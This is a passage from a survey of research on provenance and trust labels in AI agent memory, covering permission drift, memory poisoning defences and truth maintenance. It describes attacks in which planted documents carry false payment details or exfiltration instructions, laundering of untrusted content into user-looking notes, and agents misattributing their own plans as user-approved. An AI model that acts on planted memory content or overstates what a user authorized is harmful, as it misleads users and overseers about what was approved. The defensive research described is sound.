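A source label can work much better when it identifies the message that supports a claim. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of histories with the same claim from different sources, where only the user's own statement justified the later action. A model picked the main supporting message for each stored note, and software labelled the note according to that message's source. This cut the rate of forbidden actions from 16.9% to zero, while the success rate on allowed tasks stayed at about 40%.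 In a separate test, labelling every note by its least trusted possible source reduced the rates of both forbidden and allowed actions to 5.1%. The permissions in these histories never changed, so the right source was enough to make a claim usable, whereas in EAL-BENCH that source may have since changed the permission.

### Remedies that don't delete records by source

Each EAL-BENCH pair has one allowed and one forbidden request, so the numbers of blocked actions are directly comparable. The source filter blocked about 2.5 allowed actions for each forbidden one it prevented. If nine in ten requests were allowed, as might be more typical of an office, a filter with the same rates would block about 22 allowed actions for each forbidden one it prevented.

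With the event log, the writer only had to report what changed in each block. Ordinary software added the change to a permanent log and calculated the current permissions. Given correct reports, this software matched the ledger exactly, so the errors came from the writers. Across the 12,755 positions the researchers compared, the writers missed 2,959 permission changes but gave the wrong origin only 7 times. A missed grant blocks allowed work, and a missed revocation leaves an old permission in force. In procurement, the log prevented most forbidden actions with little loss of allowed work, but in finance it blocked about three quarters of the allowed trades.

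The written instruction told the writer to record only permissions that an authorized approver had actually granted. Like the filter, this is a rule about origin, but the writer applies it while reading and can ignore a colleague's message without deleting the approver's decision. The instruction sharply reduced forbidden actions in procurement and finance without blocking more allowed actions. On the generated histories with two restatements, false authority fell from 17.5% to 4.1%.

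In cybersecurity, however, forbidden actions nearly doubled with the instruction. Writers already understood who could grant permissions, and the instruction made their updates fail more often, for unknown reasons. In a smaller test with four writers, doubling the memory's size limit cut forbidden actions from 12.5% to 1.6% without the instruction, but only from 14.5% to 8.2% with it. Most of the original failures were updates that didn't fit, but the instruction also led to malformed updates.

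**Rebuilding from history** was the only remedy that reduced forbidden actions in all three domains without a noticeable loss of allowed ones. Every third block, the writer discarded its memory and wrote a new one from the full history so far. This required 1.2 to 3 times as much input text, and the amount grows as the history gets longer.

The timing of rebuilds also matters. In finance, the last update was always a rebuild, which partly explains the very good result. In a single run on the longer procurement cases, executors carried out 2.5% of forbidden requests when the last update was a rebuild. The rate was 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild, and 38.0% when the writer never rebuilt. The misleading restatements came in the last two blocks, after the rebuild, so it couldn't correct them. An agent could rebuild just before an important action, but EAL-BENCH didn't test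 that schedule.

Showing the writer a few relevant old messages at each update made no difference, presumably because the misleading text was in the new block. Giving the executor the whole history instead of a memory wasn't reliable. In cybersecurity, executors that read the raw history carried out 33.6% of forbidden requests and only 72.7% of allowed ones. Writing down the current permissions as a separate step helped, as long as the writer could see everything.

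The researchers also had writers produce up to eight candidate memories, from which a model with access to the full history chose one. This tests content checking with nearly ideal evidence. At least one candidate was completely correct in 54.2% of procurement pools, but the writers chose a correct one in only 23.8% of pools and an independent model in 25.0%. A single memory without selection was correct 32.1% of the time. The chosen memories still led to somewhat fewer forbidden actions (8.5% compared with 11.3%), so the models choosing them may have avoided the more dangerous errors while missing smaller ones.

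### From permissions to ordinary facts

The source filter's weakness with permissions probably extends to other records, and may be worse for ordinary facts. An approver's decision makes a purchase allowed, but an invoice total is correct or incorrect regardless of who states it. A filter that accepted totals only from the accounts department would reject a colleague's accurate figures and keep an accountant's typing error. If origin barely separates correct from false records of permissions, which depend on who granted them, there is less reason to expect it to separate other records clearly.

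Zhang and colleagues' grid-puzzle experiments showed that incremental updating harms ordinary knowledge too. In a further comparison, GPT-5.4 solved 43.2% of problems when it could rewrite its earlier lessons at each update, 64.0% when it could add and delete lessons but not edit them, and 76.6% when it had the raw solutions and no lessons. These results support keeping the original material, but they don't show how often an agent should rebuild its notes from it.

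The rates of false authority are less transferable. They don't estimate how often false authority occurs in a real company, because the researchers wrote the histories to include stale statements and difficult edge cases. Restrictions may also be unusually easy to lose. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

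Most ordinary facts also have no official record to check against. EAL-BENCH could measure false authority and replace a faulty memory with an exact one because its rules specified one kind of approver and a fixed set of fields. An invoice total may have an official record, but a lesson from a failed task or a guess about a user's taste doesn't.

Some facts fall in between, because no program can verify them but clear rules govern how they change. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) recommends turning each incoming event into a typed update and applying fixed rules for which statements replace others, whose statements rank higher and when statements expire. Under such rules, a new address from the user could replace the old one, but a colleague's guess at the address could not. The colleague's message would remain in memory as a report, and citing it would not delete the address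 the user gave.

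## Labels shown to the model and labels enforced by software

An agent's runtime can show a note's origin label to the model and let the model decide what to do, or it can use the label to enforce a rule itself. Suppose a note contains a new bank account number from a supplier's email and is labeled untrusted. If the runtime only shows the label, the model may still pay into that account. To prevent this, the runtime can hold any payment based on an untrusted note until the user confirms it, even if the model ignores the label.

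Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, compared the two approaches on the same tasks, first with an attacker and then without one.

### Sixty sessions in a simulated office

Motwani simulated an office assistant that handles payments and reports for 20 invented companies across 60 sessions. The user states 20 details directly, such as a supplier's payment account. Another 15 correct details appear only in outside documents. In the runs with an attacker, outside documents also contain 30 planted items. Some contradict a detail the user gave, some supply a detail the user never gave, and the rest are standing instructions to copy material to an outside address. Each model has five of these runs, for a total of 150 planted items per model.

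The model decides what to note from each document. When a request comes in, it chooses which note to use or asks the user. The runtime stores the notes and, every five sessions, merges those on the same topic.

With no defence, notes don't include their source. In the version with labels shown, the runtime marks the user's statements as trusted, and marks anything the model writes after reading an outside document in the same session as untrusted. Untrusted notes expire after 20 sessions. In the enforced version, an untrusted note can't lead to an action unless the user approves the value in a prompt that shows its source. The runtime then treats the approved value as the user's statement. It also never merges trusted notes with untrusted ones.

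The simulated user always approved correct values and approved planted ones 10% of the time. The table shows the percentage of planted items that each model saved and the percentage that later caused a wrong action.

| Model | Saved | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
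| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43 | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Showing the labels was nearly enough for four models. The labels failed mainly when the model had no trusted note to use. When a request called for an action and only untrusted notes were available, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used one in 566 cases, but Terra used one in 145 of 214 cases and Llama in 347 of 349. When a trusted note was also in view, all six models chose it in all 990 cases where they used a note.

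When software enforced the labels, planted items succeeded only because the simulated user approved them. Their success rate with Llama rose from 5% to 15% when the user approved half of the planted values. The planted texts were simple templates that didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

### The cost when nobody attacks

Motwani then removed the planted items and repeated the work. The next table gives the percentage of requests each model completed correctly without involving the user.

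| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 93 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95 | 82 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98 | 90 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 70 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89 | 75 | 86 |

All six models reached the same figure under enforcement because of how Motwani designed the tasks. Each of the 15 outside details required one exchange with the user, the first time the agent needed it for an action. After that, the detail counted as the user's own statement and didn't expire. Each run had 105 requests with a known answer, so the 15 exchanges came to 14%.

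The number of exchanges with the user therefore depends on how many different outside facts an agent relies on, not on how many requests it handles. If the same 15 details had served 1,050 requests, the agent would still have needed 15 exchanges, involving the user in only 1.4% of requests. An agent that deals with a new supplier every day would have to keep asking the user.

The exchange took a different form in different models:

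| Model, labels enforced | User approved a prompt | Agent had the detail but asked | Agent no longer had the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 9% | 5% |

Llama never sent the user a question on its own. It proposed the value from the email, and the runtime then prompted the user to confirm it. This is fairly easy for the user, who sees the value and its source and only has to approve. If confirmed requests count as completed, Llama still completed 96% of all requests and Terra 92%.

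Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never triggered a confirmation prompt, because they never proposed an untrusted value for an action. They instead sent the user open questions, although their notes already contained the correct answers. The questions turned out to be unnecessary, but the models had no way to verify the notes.

Most of the missing details had expired before the agent needed them. Others were missing because some models never saved them. Legitimate documents contained eight different payout accounts, of which Luna saved none and Haiku saved three. This caution lowered both models' scores even when no defence was in use.

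The labels were also coarser than they could have been. A legitimate fact was labeled untrusted if the agent noted it in the same session as an outside document, even if the two were unrelated. Motwani expects more precise tracking to reduce this problem, but didn't measure by how much.

An origin rule doesn't disrupt an agent's work if all the content comes from a trusted source. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four memory defences on ordinary conversations with no attack. One was a filter designed to block anything the user hadn't written. The conversations had no record of origin, so the software treated every message as the user's, and the filter never blocked anything. We can't predict from this result how much the filter would disrupt an agent that reads email.

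Bhowmik's tests also show that judging memories by their content can discard them without good reason, even when there is no attacker. In one defence, a model read each retrieved memory without its source and decided whether to trust it. It dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In a blind audit of 50 sampled drops, only 2 were justified by the memory's content. Accuracy changed by 0.6 percentage points, well within chance variation, so the dropped memories may seldom have mattered.

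### How the user's own answers became untrusted

The most cautious models, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku, completed 70% to 75% of requests without involving the user when they only saw the labels, compared with 86% when software enforced them. The difference came from merging.

Suppose the agent saves a note of a supplier's account number from an email, and the runtime labels the note untrusted. When the user requests a payment, the model asks the user for the account number. The user gives the same number as the email, and the agent saves it in a second note. At the next consolidation, the runtime merges the two notes. Under the joining rule, the merged note takes the lower trust level and the earlier expiry date. When the next payment is due, the model is shown an untrusted note and asks the user again.

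Over the five runs with labels shown, Sonnet had 130 exchanges with the user, and 55 of them were about a detail the user had already supplied. For Gemini the figures were 155 and 80, and for Haiku 129 and 54. Without the repeats, each model had 75 exchanges, one for each of the 15 outside details in each run. Repeated questions therefore account for the whole difference from the runs where software enforced the labels.

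The enforced version both restricted actions and kept trusted notes separate. The confirmation prompts never appeared for these three models, so their improvement must have come from how the runtime stored and ranked the notes. Motwani didn't test a runtime that keeps the notes separate but leaves decisions to the model. That combination might suit models that reliably respect labels.

Llama had the opposite result. With labels shown, it completed 93% of requests without the user because it used the untrusted notes anyway.

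### Every question was a false positive

For the runs without an attacker, Motwani removed the planted errors and didn't replace them with accidental ones, so every outside detail was correct. The runtime still marked 15 of the 35 correct details that the agent needed as untrusted, a false-positive rate of 43%. Because there were no errors to find, these runs can't measure recall or show whether labels catch drift.

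Judging by its rules, the runtime would bring some honest errors to the user's attention. For example, if a supplier misprinted its account number in an email, the runtime would label the note untrusted, giving the user a chance to correct it. Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer, but a real user might look up the number in the same email, and the runtime would then store the misprint as the user's own statement.

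Like other taint rules, this one would not flag mistakes the agent makes with trusted inputs. In the enforced version, a value from the user also outranks any other, so if a supplier really did change its account after the user gave it, the agent could keep paying into the old one. Motwani's companies never changed their details, so the runs didn't test this.

### Whether the source changes what a model does

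A label shown to the model helps only if the model takes it into account. Liao, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) by changing only the stated source of a sentence. They wrote or adapted 450 tasks in which a model chooses a single next action. They added a sentence to each task, either supporting the correct action or suggesting a different one, and labeled it as coming from a trusted current source or an untrusted external one.

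Across five open-weight models, switching an extra sentence's marker between trusted and untrusted changed the model's choice in 1.7% of cases when the sentence supported the correct action and in 5.4% when it suggested a different one. Without the extra sentence, the models made errors in 6.7% of cases. Adding a sentence that suggested a different action raised the error rate to 12.2% if it was marked trusted and 9.5% if it was marked untrusted, so the untrusted marker prevented only about half of the added errors.

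These prompts also contained a written policy on which sources the model could rely on. The policy reduced the error rate from 14.9% to 9.5% with an untrusted competing sentence, and from 15.9% to 12.2% with a trusted one. Changing the marker had about the same effect with or without the policy. The policy seems to have made the models more accurate in general, without making them much more sensitive to the source.

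An outdated note can also have an influence that appears only when better evidence is missing. In one task, the user authorises two bags for a flight, but an old preference is for four. The small model Qwen3-4B chose two. When Liao and colleagues removed the user's current instruction, it chose four, and when they removed the old preference as well, it chose two again. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of the comparisons in which they removed a piece of valid evidence. The tasks deliberately included conflicting material, so the rate doesn't estimate everyday errors. But compaction can also remove a current instruction during ordinary use.

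Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested outdated notes directly, with no attacker. In one example, the prompt contains a current calendar entry for a meeting in Room B and an old note that gives Room A. They used four sizes of the model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The three larger ones practically always ignored a plain old note. The researchers then changed how the note looked and measured how much more often the models followed it:

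| Change to the outdated note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading that identified it as a note removed | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Date made newer than the current entry | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Official-sounding source added | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |

The figures are in percentage points. A wrong date did the most damage in the larger models, which could read dates correctly and relied on them. A date one day newer was enough to cause the damage, and restoring the heading removed the effect. Memory software could cause the same problem without an attacker by dating each rewritten note to the day of the rewrite.

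Adding metadata improved accuracy at every size, but more for the two larger models. Having software resolve the conflict before the model saw it brought all four close to perfect accuracy. As in Motwani's experiment, having the software act on the information worked for all the models, while showing it to them worked for only some. The software needs a correct date or another reliable way to tell which value is current.

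### What a label has to convey

The wording of a label can matter as much as its presence. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models memories that didn't justify a particular action. The models took the action in 50.3% of cases when the memory didn't mention its source, and in 40.5% when it named the source in ordinary language. With a separate label for the memory's authority, the rate fell to 5.8%, and the models completed allowed tasks about as often as before. An explicit label means the model doesn't have to work out what the source implies. Even with this label, GPT-5.4 mini took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases.

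Naming a source can also bias the model. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested twelve models on tasks such as recommending news and selecting research papers. Several consistently preferred certain sources, sometimes regardless of the content, and kept doing so when the prompt told them not to.

A general warning is less useful than a specific label. Kwon gave five models a false memory about a user's access rights and marked it "unverified". Two of them wrongly granted 77% of requests, the same as without the warning, while the other three wrongly granted between 18% and 71%. When the memory was correct, the same warning made models unnecessarily refer up to 74% of requests to a human.

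Telling the models not to trust the memory prevented every wrong grant, but when the memory was correct, they referred every request to a human. When the agent could compare the memory with a reliable staff directory, all three models tested decided every request correctly. In this case, the agent needed the directory to check whether Alice was an admin, because the warning was only an instruction to be careful.

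### Labels that name the owner

An owner label can directly prevent errors that happen because a note belongs to someone else. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studies agents that find another user's login details in a shared memory. The details are valid, and no attacker is involved. The tests used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users.

Agents rarely used another user's login when the software retrieved notes in the usual way. Such a login appeared for 84.7% of the apps an agent needed, but agents used one in at most 3 of 60 runs. The researchers therefore created a harder test, in which they replaced the current user's login for one app with another person's and presented it as the current user's own. Each of the seven models then used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs.

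To measure the effect of the owner's name alone, So and colleagues compared notes that were identical except for the name. Naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. Where and how the name appeared also made a difference, as these counts out of 35 runs show:

| How the memory presented the other person's login | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No owner named | 31 | 31 |
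| No owner named, but an instruction to use only the user's own logins | 13 | 25 |
| Correct owner in a tag at the end of the line | 23 | 28 |
| Correct owner at the start of the line | 4 | 3 |
| Current user wrongly named as owner at the start | 32 | 30 |

In one run with a tag at the end, the agent bought earbuds with the other person's saved card and still passed the benchmark's official test.

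In the last row, models shown the wrong owner used the login about as often as models shown no owner. Guessing the owner later is also unreliable. A model with a list of all the users identified the owner of 69% of unlabelled notes, and none when the username was a phone number. The runtime should therefore record the logged-in user as the owner when it creates the note.

Owner labels modestly reduced task completion. When memory held only the current user's own logins, each model completed three to five fewer tasks if the notes were written as short accounts that named the owner. In a test with DeepSeek, a filter that kept only the current user's notes eliminated misuse but left the memory empty for 44 to 48 of 60 tasks. The agent then had to obtain the login elsewhere, which was always possible in AppWorld.

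Labels were less dependable for preferences. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* examined failed tasks in which the agent had seen other users' labelled preferences, and confirmed that the agent had misapplied them in about 3.4% of those failures on each of two benchmarks. For the model Gemma 4 on coding tasks, the rate was 10.7%. In one case, an agent ordered a user's milk tea hot because another user had ordered it that way, then attributed the choice to the current user's past preference. A model judged whether preferences had been misapplied, and the audit didn't measure how many cases it missed.

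In another version of the same experiments, the software retrieved only the current user's preferences. Agents could still learn from other users' general experience, such as how to carry out a booking. All four models had higher average scores with this restriction than with labelled preferences from everyone, by 0.2 to 3.2 points on service tasks and 1.3 to 7.6 points on coding tasks. Part of the gain may have come from space in the context, since other users' preferences took up to three of the ten places for preferences in the labelled version.

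## Tracing an error to its source, and how the trail is lost

Even when a record of origin doesn't predict errors, it shows what else depends on a faulty note once someone has found the error. If a user notices that the agent recorded a €4,718 invoice as €4,118, the runtime can follow the links from that note to the monthly summary, and from there to the payment that went out without a signature.

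Correcting only the original note is not enough. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) corrected false facts in an agent's memory and then asked it 462 questions. The agent answered 90.7% correctly when its memory still held a conclusion drawn from the false fact, and 99.6% after the researchers removed that conclusion.

### Withdrawing a belief when its support falls

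Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for another program's conclusions. The reasoning program supplies each conclusion with a justification, which lists the statements the conclusion follows from. The truth maintenance system marks a conclusion "in" if all the statements in at least one of its justifications are in, and "out" otherwise. When a statement changes status, the system rechecks whatever depends on it.

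Suppose a company requires a manager's signature for any payment above €4,500 and for the first payment to a new supplier. The agent notes that a payment needs a signature, and both reasons apply.

| What the agent learns, in order | Total above €4,500 | New supplier | "Needs a signature" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original facts | In | In | In |
| The total is really €4,118 | Out | In | In |
| The company has paid this supplier before | Out | Out | Out |

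The first correction leaves the note in place because the note has a second support. The second correction removes that support, so the system withdraws the note by marking it "out". This means the agent has no remaining reason to believe the note, which is different from having a reason to believe the opposite. The system also has to withdraw two notes that cite only each other, or they could both remain after the original evidence is gone.

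de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, stored the dependencies differently. That system labels each statement with the sets of basic assumptions from which it follows. If $T$ is the high total, $S$ is the supplier being new, and the company's rules are fixed, the label of the note is

$$L(\text{needs a signature}) = \{\{T\}, \{S\}\}$$

If the agent also assumes that the manager is away, $A$, and concludes that the payment must therefore wait, that conclusion gets the label $\{\{T,A\},\{S,A\}\}$. A statement holds if the current assumptions include every member of at least one set in its label, so the program can check this without retracing the reasoning.

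The labels also let the program work with contradictory information. Doyle's kind of system has to keep all the claims it currently accepts consistent, so it must drop one of two conflicting claims before continuing. De Kleer's system records that the two assumptions can't hold together and rules out only conclusions that depend on both. An agent with an invoice for €4,718 and an order confirmation for €4,118 could keep the consequences of each price separate until someone found out which was right.

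### Dependencies in an agent's memory

The older systems received their justifications from a program that tracked which statements it had used. An agent's notes are ordinary sentences, so a model usually has to identify what each note depends on. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a memory system called Tether that records these dependencies when the agent writes a note.

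In one example, an agent checks a software library called grouse, and the library passes. Grouse relies on another component, which relies on a signing key called onyx. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a security notice saying that the key is no longer valid. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish grouse. The agent retrieves its note that grouse passed the check, which was true when the agent wrote it, but retrieves nothing about onyx.

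With Tether, a note about a check also lists the exact versions it depends on. When the agent retrieves the note, ordinary software follows these links through the whole memory. If anything in the chain has failed or has a newer version, the software shows the result as unsettled, and the agent has to run the check again.

The researchers tested this in long simulated histories without an attacker, telling the agent to reuse results already established in memory. With a memory that stored facts separately, the agent published 62% of the objects whose failure was further up the chain. With Tether, it published 0.3% and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Discarding all earlier results after any failure was just as safe but required 32% more checks than Tether.

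Tether's links worked better when software acted on them than when the agent had to interpret them. When the researchers showed the agent the linked records instead of withdrawing the result, the agent published 2.6% of the objects that had a failure further up the chain.

Tether withdraws a result if any of its supports fails, which suits a library that needs all its parts. Other conclusions need only one of several supports. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method that starts from notes already known to be faulty, follows their links, and keeps a conclusion if it also cites at least one unaffected source. In 150 test cases, the method produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a model judged what to repair. However, when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure recurred in 26.6% of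 cases, compared with 12.1% for the model judge.

The researchers attribute the recurrence to repeating only the steps needed for the new answer. Their support rule is also lenient. For example, it keeps a whole travel plan if one good source supports the destination, even if the budget came from the faulty note.

An agent can withdraw a note without deleting it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, adapted truth maintenance to agent memory by giving notes four possible states instead of two. When a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the system stops treating the old address as current but keeps it for questions about the past. PACMI answered all such questions correctly, while a comparison system that rewrote notes in place answered 42% correctly.

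The benefit of following dependencies was less clear in that experiment. Without this step, PACMI made 11 errors on 300 questions instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.057$). Each case had only six earlier notes, and the new information was nearly always in the context, so the model could often work out the consequences itself. The researchers also supplied the dependency links, which an agent would normally have to find.

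### How complete the record has to be

Many conclusions that depend on a false fact still hold after the fact is corrected. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, an agent drew yes-or-no conclusions from 24 facts, six of them initially false, and then drew further conclusions from those. Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed a new answer.

The researchers had a model list only the notes that materially supported each conclusion. On the longest chains, following these links reached about half of all dependent notes but at least 95% of the wrong ones. Randomly chosen links, matched for number and accuracy, reached about two thirds of the wrong notes.

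The selected links did better because they nearly always included what Chae and colleagues call a certificate, a set of inputs that is enough to settle the conclusion whatever the other inputs are. For example, "the supplier is new" is a certificate for the note that a payment needs a signature. If the runtime recorded only that link, it could safely keep the note when the invoice total changed. If the supplier turned out not to be new, the agent would have to recompute the note from all the inputs, including the total. The shorter record saves recalculation, but the agent must still be able to identify all the inputs the rule requires.

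It is less reliable to link a note only to inputs whose removal alone would change it. While both reasons for the signature hold, removing either one changes nothing, so this test would record no links. If both reasons later turned out to be wrong, the runtime wouldn't detect that the note needed updating.

### From a summary back to the original

Links can also lead backward, from a note to the text it came from. In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built TierMem, a memory with two levels. The lower level stores the full history in pages of about 1,000 tokens, which the agent can't change. The upper level contains short summaries, each linked to the pages it came from.

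When a question arrives, a small model called the router reads the relevant summaries and decides whether they are enough to answer it. If they aren't, the agent opens the linked pages, then searches the rest of the history if necessary. For example, a summary might reduce "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences". When the user later asks whether a snack is safe, the agent needs the original sentence.

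On the conversation benchmark LoCoMo, the summary-based systems in the comparison failed on between 14.7% and 23.3% of questions because their summaries had lost the evidence. TierMem answered 85.1% correctly, compared with 75.5% when it used only its summaries and 87.3% when it always consulted the full history. Zhu and colleagues report that TierMem used 54% less input text than when it always consulted the full history. The reduction was about 46% if the text read by the router is included.

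Most of the accuracy gain came from keeping the originals. Without the links, the agent could still search the history and answered 83.6% of questions correctly. When the router sent the agent to the history, the links raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.7%. The router recognized only 72% of the questions that needed the originals, perhaps because a summary often gives no sign of what it has left out.

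### Finding the memory behind a bad action

These repair methods require knowing which note or fact is wrong. Sometimes the only evidence is a bad action the agent took after reading several notes. Pan and colleagues address this case with DriftGuard, which tests whether the agent would have acted differently without a particular memory.

DriftGuard returns to the moment before the action and runs the rest of the task twice. One run uses the original memories. In the other, a model has rewritten one memory to remove the suspected harmful part while keeping its ordinary facts. DriftGuard records whether the action changed, whether an attack or a rule violation disappeared, and whether the task succeeded. It repeats the comparison and takes a majority vote because an agent's behaviour can vary between runs.

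An airline-booking example shows why this can be more informative than reading the notes. One of the agent's five memories looks suspicious but is harmless. Only neutralising a different, routine-looking memory changes the outcome, because that memory sends the payment to the wrong place.

Testing five memories this way requires five additional runs, each of which may call tools. This is too slow while a user is waiting, so the researchers do these runs in advance and train a smaller model to predict the results. During normal use, the smaller model scores each retrieved memory before the agent acts.

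Pan and colleagues built DriftGuard for attacks and tested it on them. An honest error involves no attack to remove and often no rule violation, so two of the four measurements might never change. Judging whether a task recovered also requires knowing what a correct result looks like. Changing one memory at a time can also miss a cause. If an agent has copied the same wrong invoice total into two notes, neutralising only one of them may leave the payment unchanged.

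DriftGuard does not use records of where content came from. It can identify which memory changed an action, but tracing that memory to its source still requires recorded links.

### How ordinary rewriting breaks the trail

Repair reaches only the dependencies that someone recorded. *MemTX* (2026), which describes a system that withdraws a belief together with everything derived from it, acknowledges this limit. The system also can't undo some actions, such as a refund that has already gone through.

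Summaries often leave these dependencies out. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a rewritten note can keep a claim intact while losing who made it. Readers then can't tell whether the claim was a user's preference, the model's inference or an official policy, and checking the wording later can't recover the source. Merging notes causes a related problem. In Motwani's simulations, the runtime combined a user's answer with an email and treated the result as untrusted.

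This can happen without an attacker. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites a user's report that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, summarized a session and presented its own plan as something the user had authorized.

Dependencies are also harder to record when users state them separately from the request for a check. In most of the Tether experiments, users stated what an object depended on in the same message that asked for the check, and the memory recorded 99.8% of the dependencies. When users gave this information one session before the check, the memory recorded 84%, and the agent published 9.4% of the objects with a failure further up the chain. When they gave it two sessions after the check, those figures were 66% and 22.1%.

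The missing links explain nearly all of this increase. The agent published 1 of 370 failing objects when memory had the complete chain, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

### Asking the model who said what

If the runtime has no record of a statement's source, it could ask the model whether the statement came from the user or from the model itself. Psychologists call the ability to make this distinction reality monitoring. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested this ability in six models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families.

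Sometimes the researchers gave the model a pair of words and asked it to repeat the second. Other times they gave it only the first word, and the model made up the second. The model then had to identify whether the second word came from the researchers or from itself.

In the first experiment, the question came immediately after each pair. All six models recognized their own words 100% of the time. Their accuracy on supplied words ranged from close to chance, for the smallest model in one condition, to 100% for others. The strongest predictor of a mistake was whether the model had miscopied the supplied word.

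In the second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about the source. Without feedback, they correctly attributed 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of the words they had made up, most of which they attributed to someone else.

Despite this reversal, the models identified the source correctly only about 57% of the time across both kinds of word, when guessing would give 50%. Most tended to answer "external" regardless of the true source, although Llama 3.3 70B distinguished the two fairly well. With feedback after each answer on whether it was right, average accuracy was about 57% for both kinds of word. The models' stated confidence in this experiment was not a useful guide to whether an answer was correct.

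Isolated word pairs are much simpler than an agent's notes, and the models tested are older than those in many current agents. The researchers also used the software's default context length, which may have cut some earlier turns from longer conversations. Still, the direction of the errors is a concern for memory, because an agent that mistakes its own guess for the user's statement will trust the guess too much. The runtime can avoid this by recording who produced each message when it arrives.

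### When outside content looks like the user's own

Security researchers call a similar loss of source "provenance laundering". Xu, Xiao and colleagues studied agents that read outside content in one task and use their notes about it in another (*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, 2026). If an agent reads a web page's recommendation for handling a task and records it as the user's usual procedure, it may later treat the recommendation as if the user had approved it.

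In tests based on office tasks, small models turned between 95.8% and 100% of the attackers' texts into notes that looked like user history, an established procedure or a confirmation. The models' instructions didn't ask them to track how much to trust each source. Some of the texts also imitated user preferences, so the rate for ordinary web pages could be lower.

The researchers' defence, PPMF, keeps the source in a separate record that the model can't edit. It applies the joining rule to each claim separately, so a note that combines an invoice total with an exchange rate from the web can keep a different source for each figure. Before a risky action, software checks the sources of the relevant claims. When the source records were correct, no unauthorized high-risk action passed this check in the tests.

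Louck makes a more general argument for recording the source when the agent writes a note. Let $D(x)$ be the trust label that a defence gives to note $x$. Unlike the labels in the lattice described earlier, a higher label here means more trust. The defence is "malleable" if some rewriting $\tau$ can raise the label without approval from a trusted source:

$$D(\tau(x)) \sqsupset D(x)$$

Louck considers three ways to lose track of where content came from. The agent can summarize untrusted content in its own words, a trusted tool can repeat it, or several untrusted notes can appear to confirm each other. Louck shows that a defence is malleable if it relies on a note's wording or on a derivation history inferred from that wording. Intuitively, if a note from the user and a rewritten web page contain the same words, a program that sees only the words must treat them alike.

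In a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, an unsafe action is possible without a source label fixed when content is written to memory. With such a label, the confirmation rules in Louck's system, described earlier, prevent every unsafe action. A program verified both results by checking every state the model could reach, 3,270 of them for the second result. Louck also argues that the protection extends to larger memories, but part of that argument has not been checked by computer.

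The source label also has to stay with the content when it passes through trusted tools. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a defence that limits how much influence untrusted sources can have. Every attack succeeded when planted content took on the trust level of a trusted tool it passed through, and none succeeded when the content kept its original level. But the limit also held back correct information from low-trust sources.

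### When the rewriting is innocent

Louck's argument about wording applies regardless of anyone's motives. If an agent takes a note from an honest web page without keeping the source, the note can look just like one based on the user's statement. The Codex summary lost the difference between a plan and an approval in the same way.

The argument shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often it occurs. Accidental errors don't adapt to a defence, so a method that recovers the right source for most notes can still be useful.

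The Tether experiments give some idea of how much harm an incomplete record does. When the researchers randomly removed 5%, 10% and 20% of the links, the agent published 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2%, respectively, of the objects with a failure further up the chain. That share grew roughly in proportion to the missing links, and even with 20% of them removed it was far below the 62% published without any links. An attacker could do more harm than random removal by targeting the links that protect a payment.

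A trust label alone isn't enough to repair the damage from an ordinary error. If a supplier reports an error in its March invoice, the runtime has to find the notes that came from that invoice, but a label such as "untrusted external" could apply to hundreds of notes.

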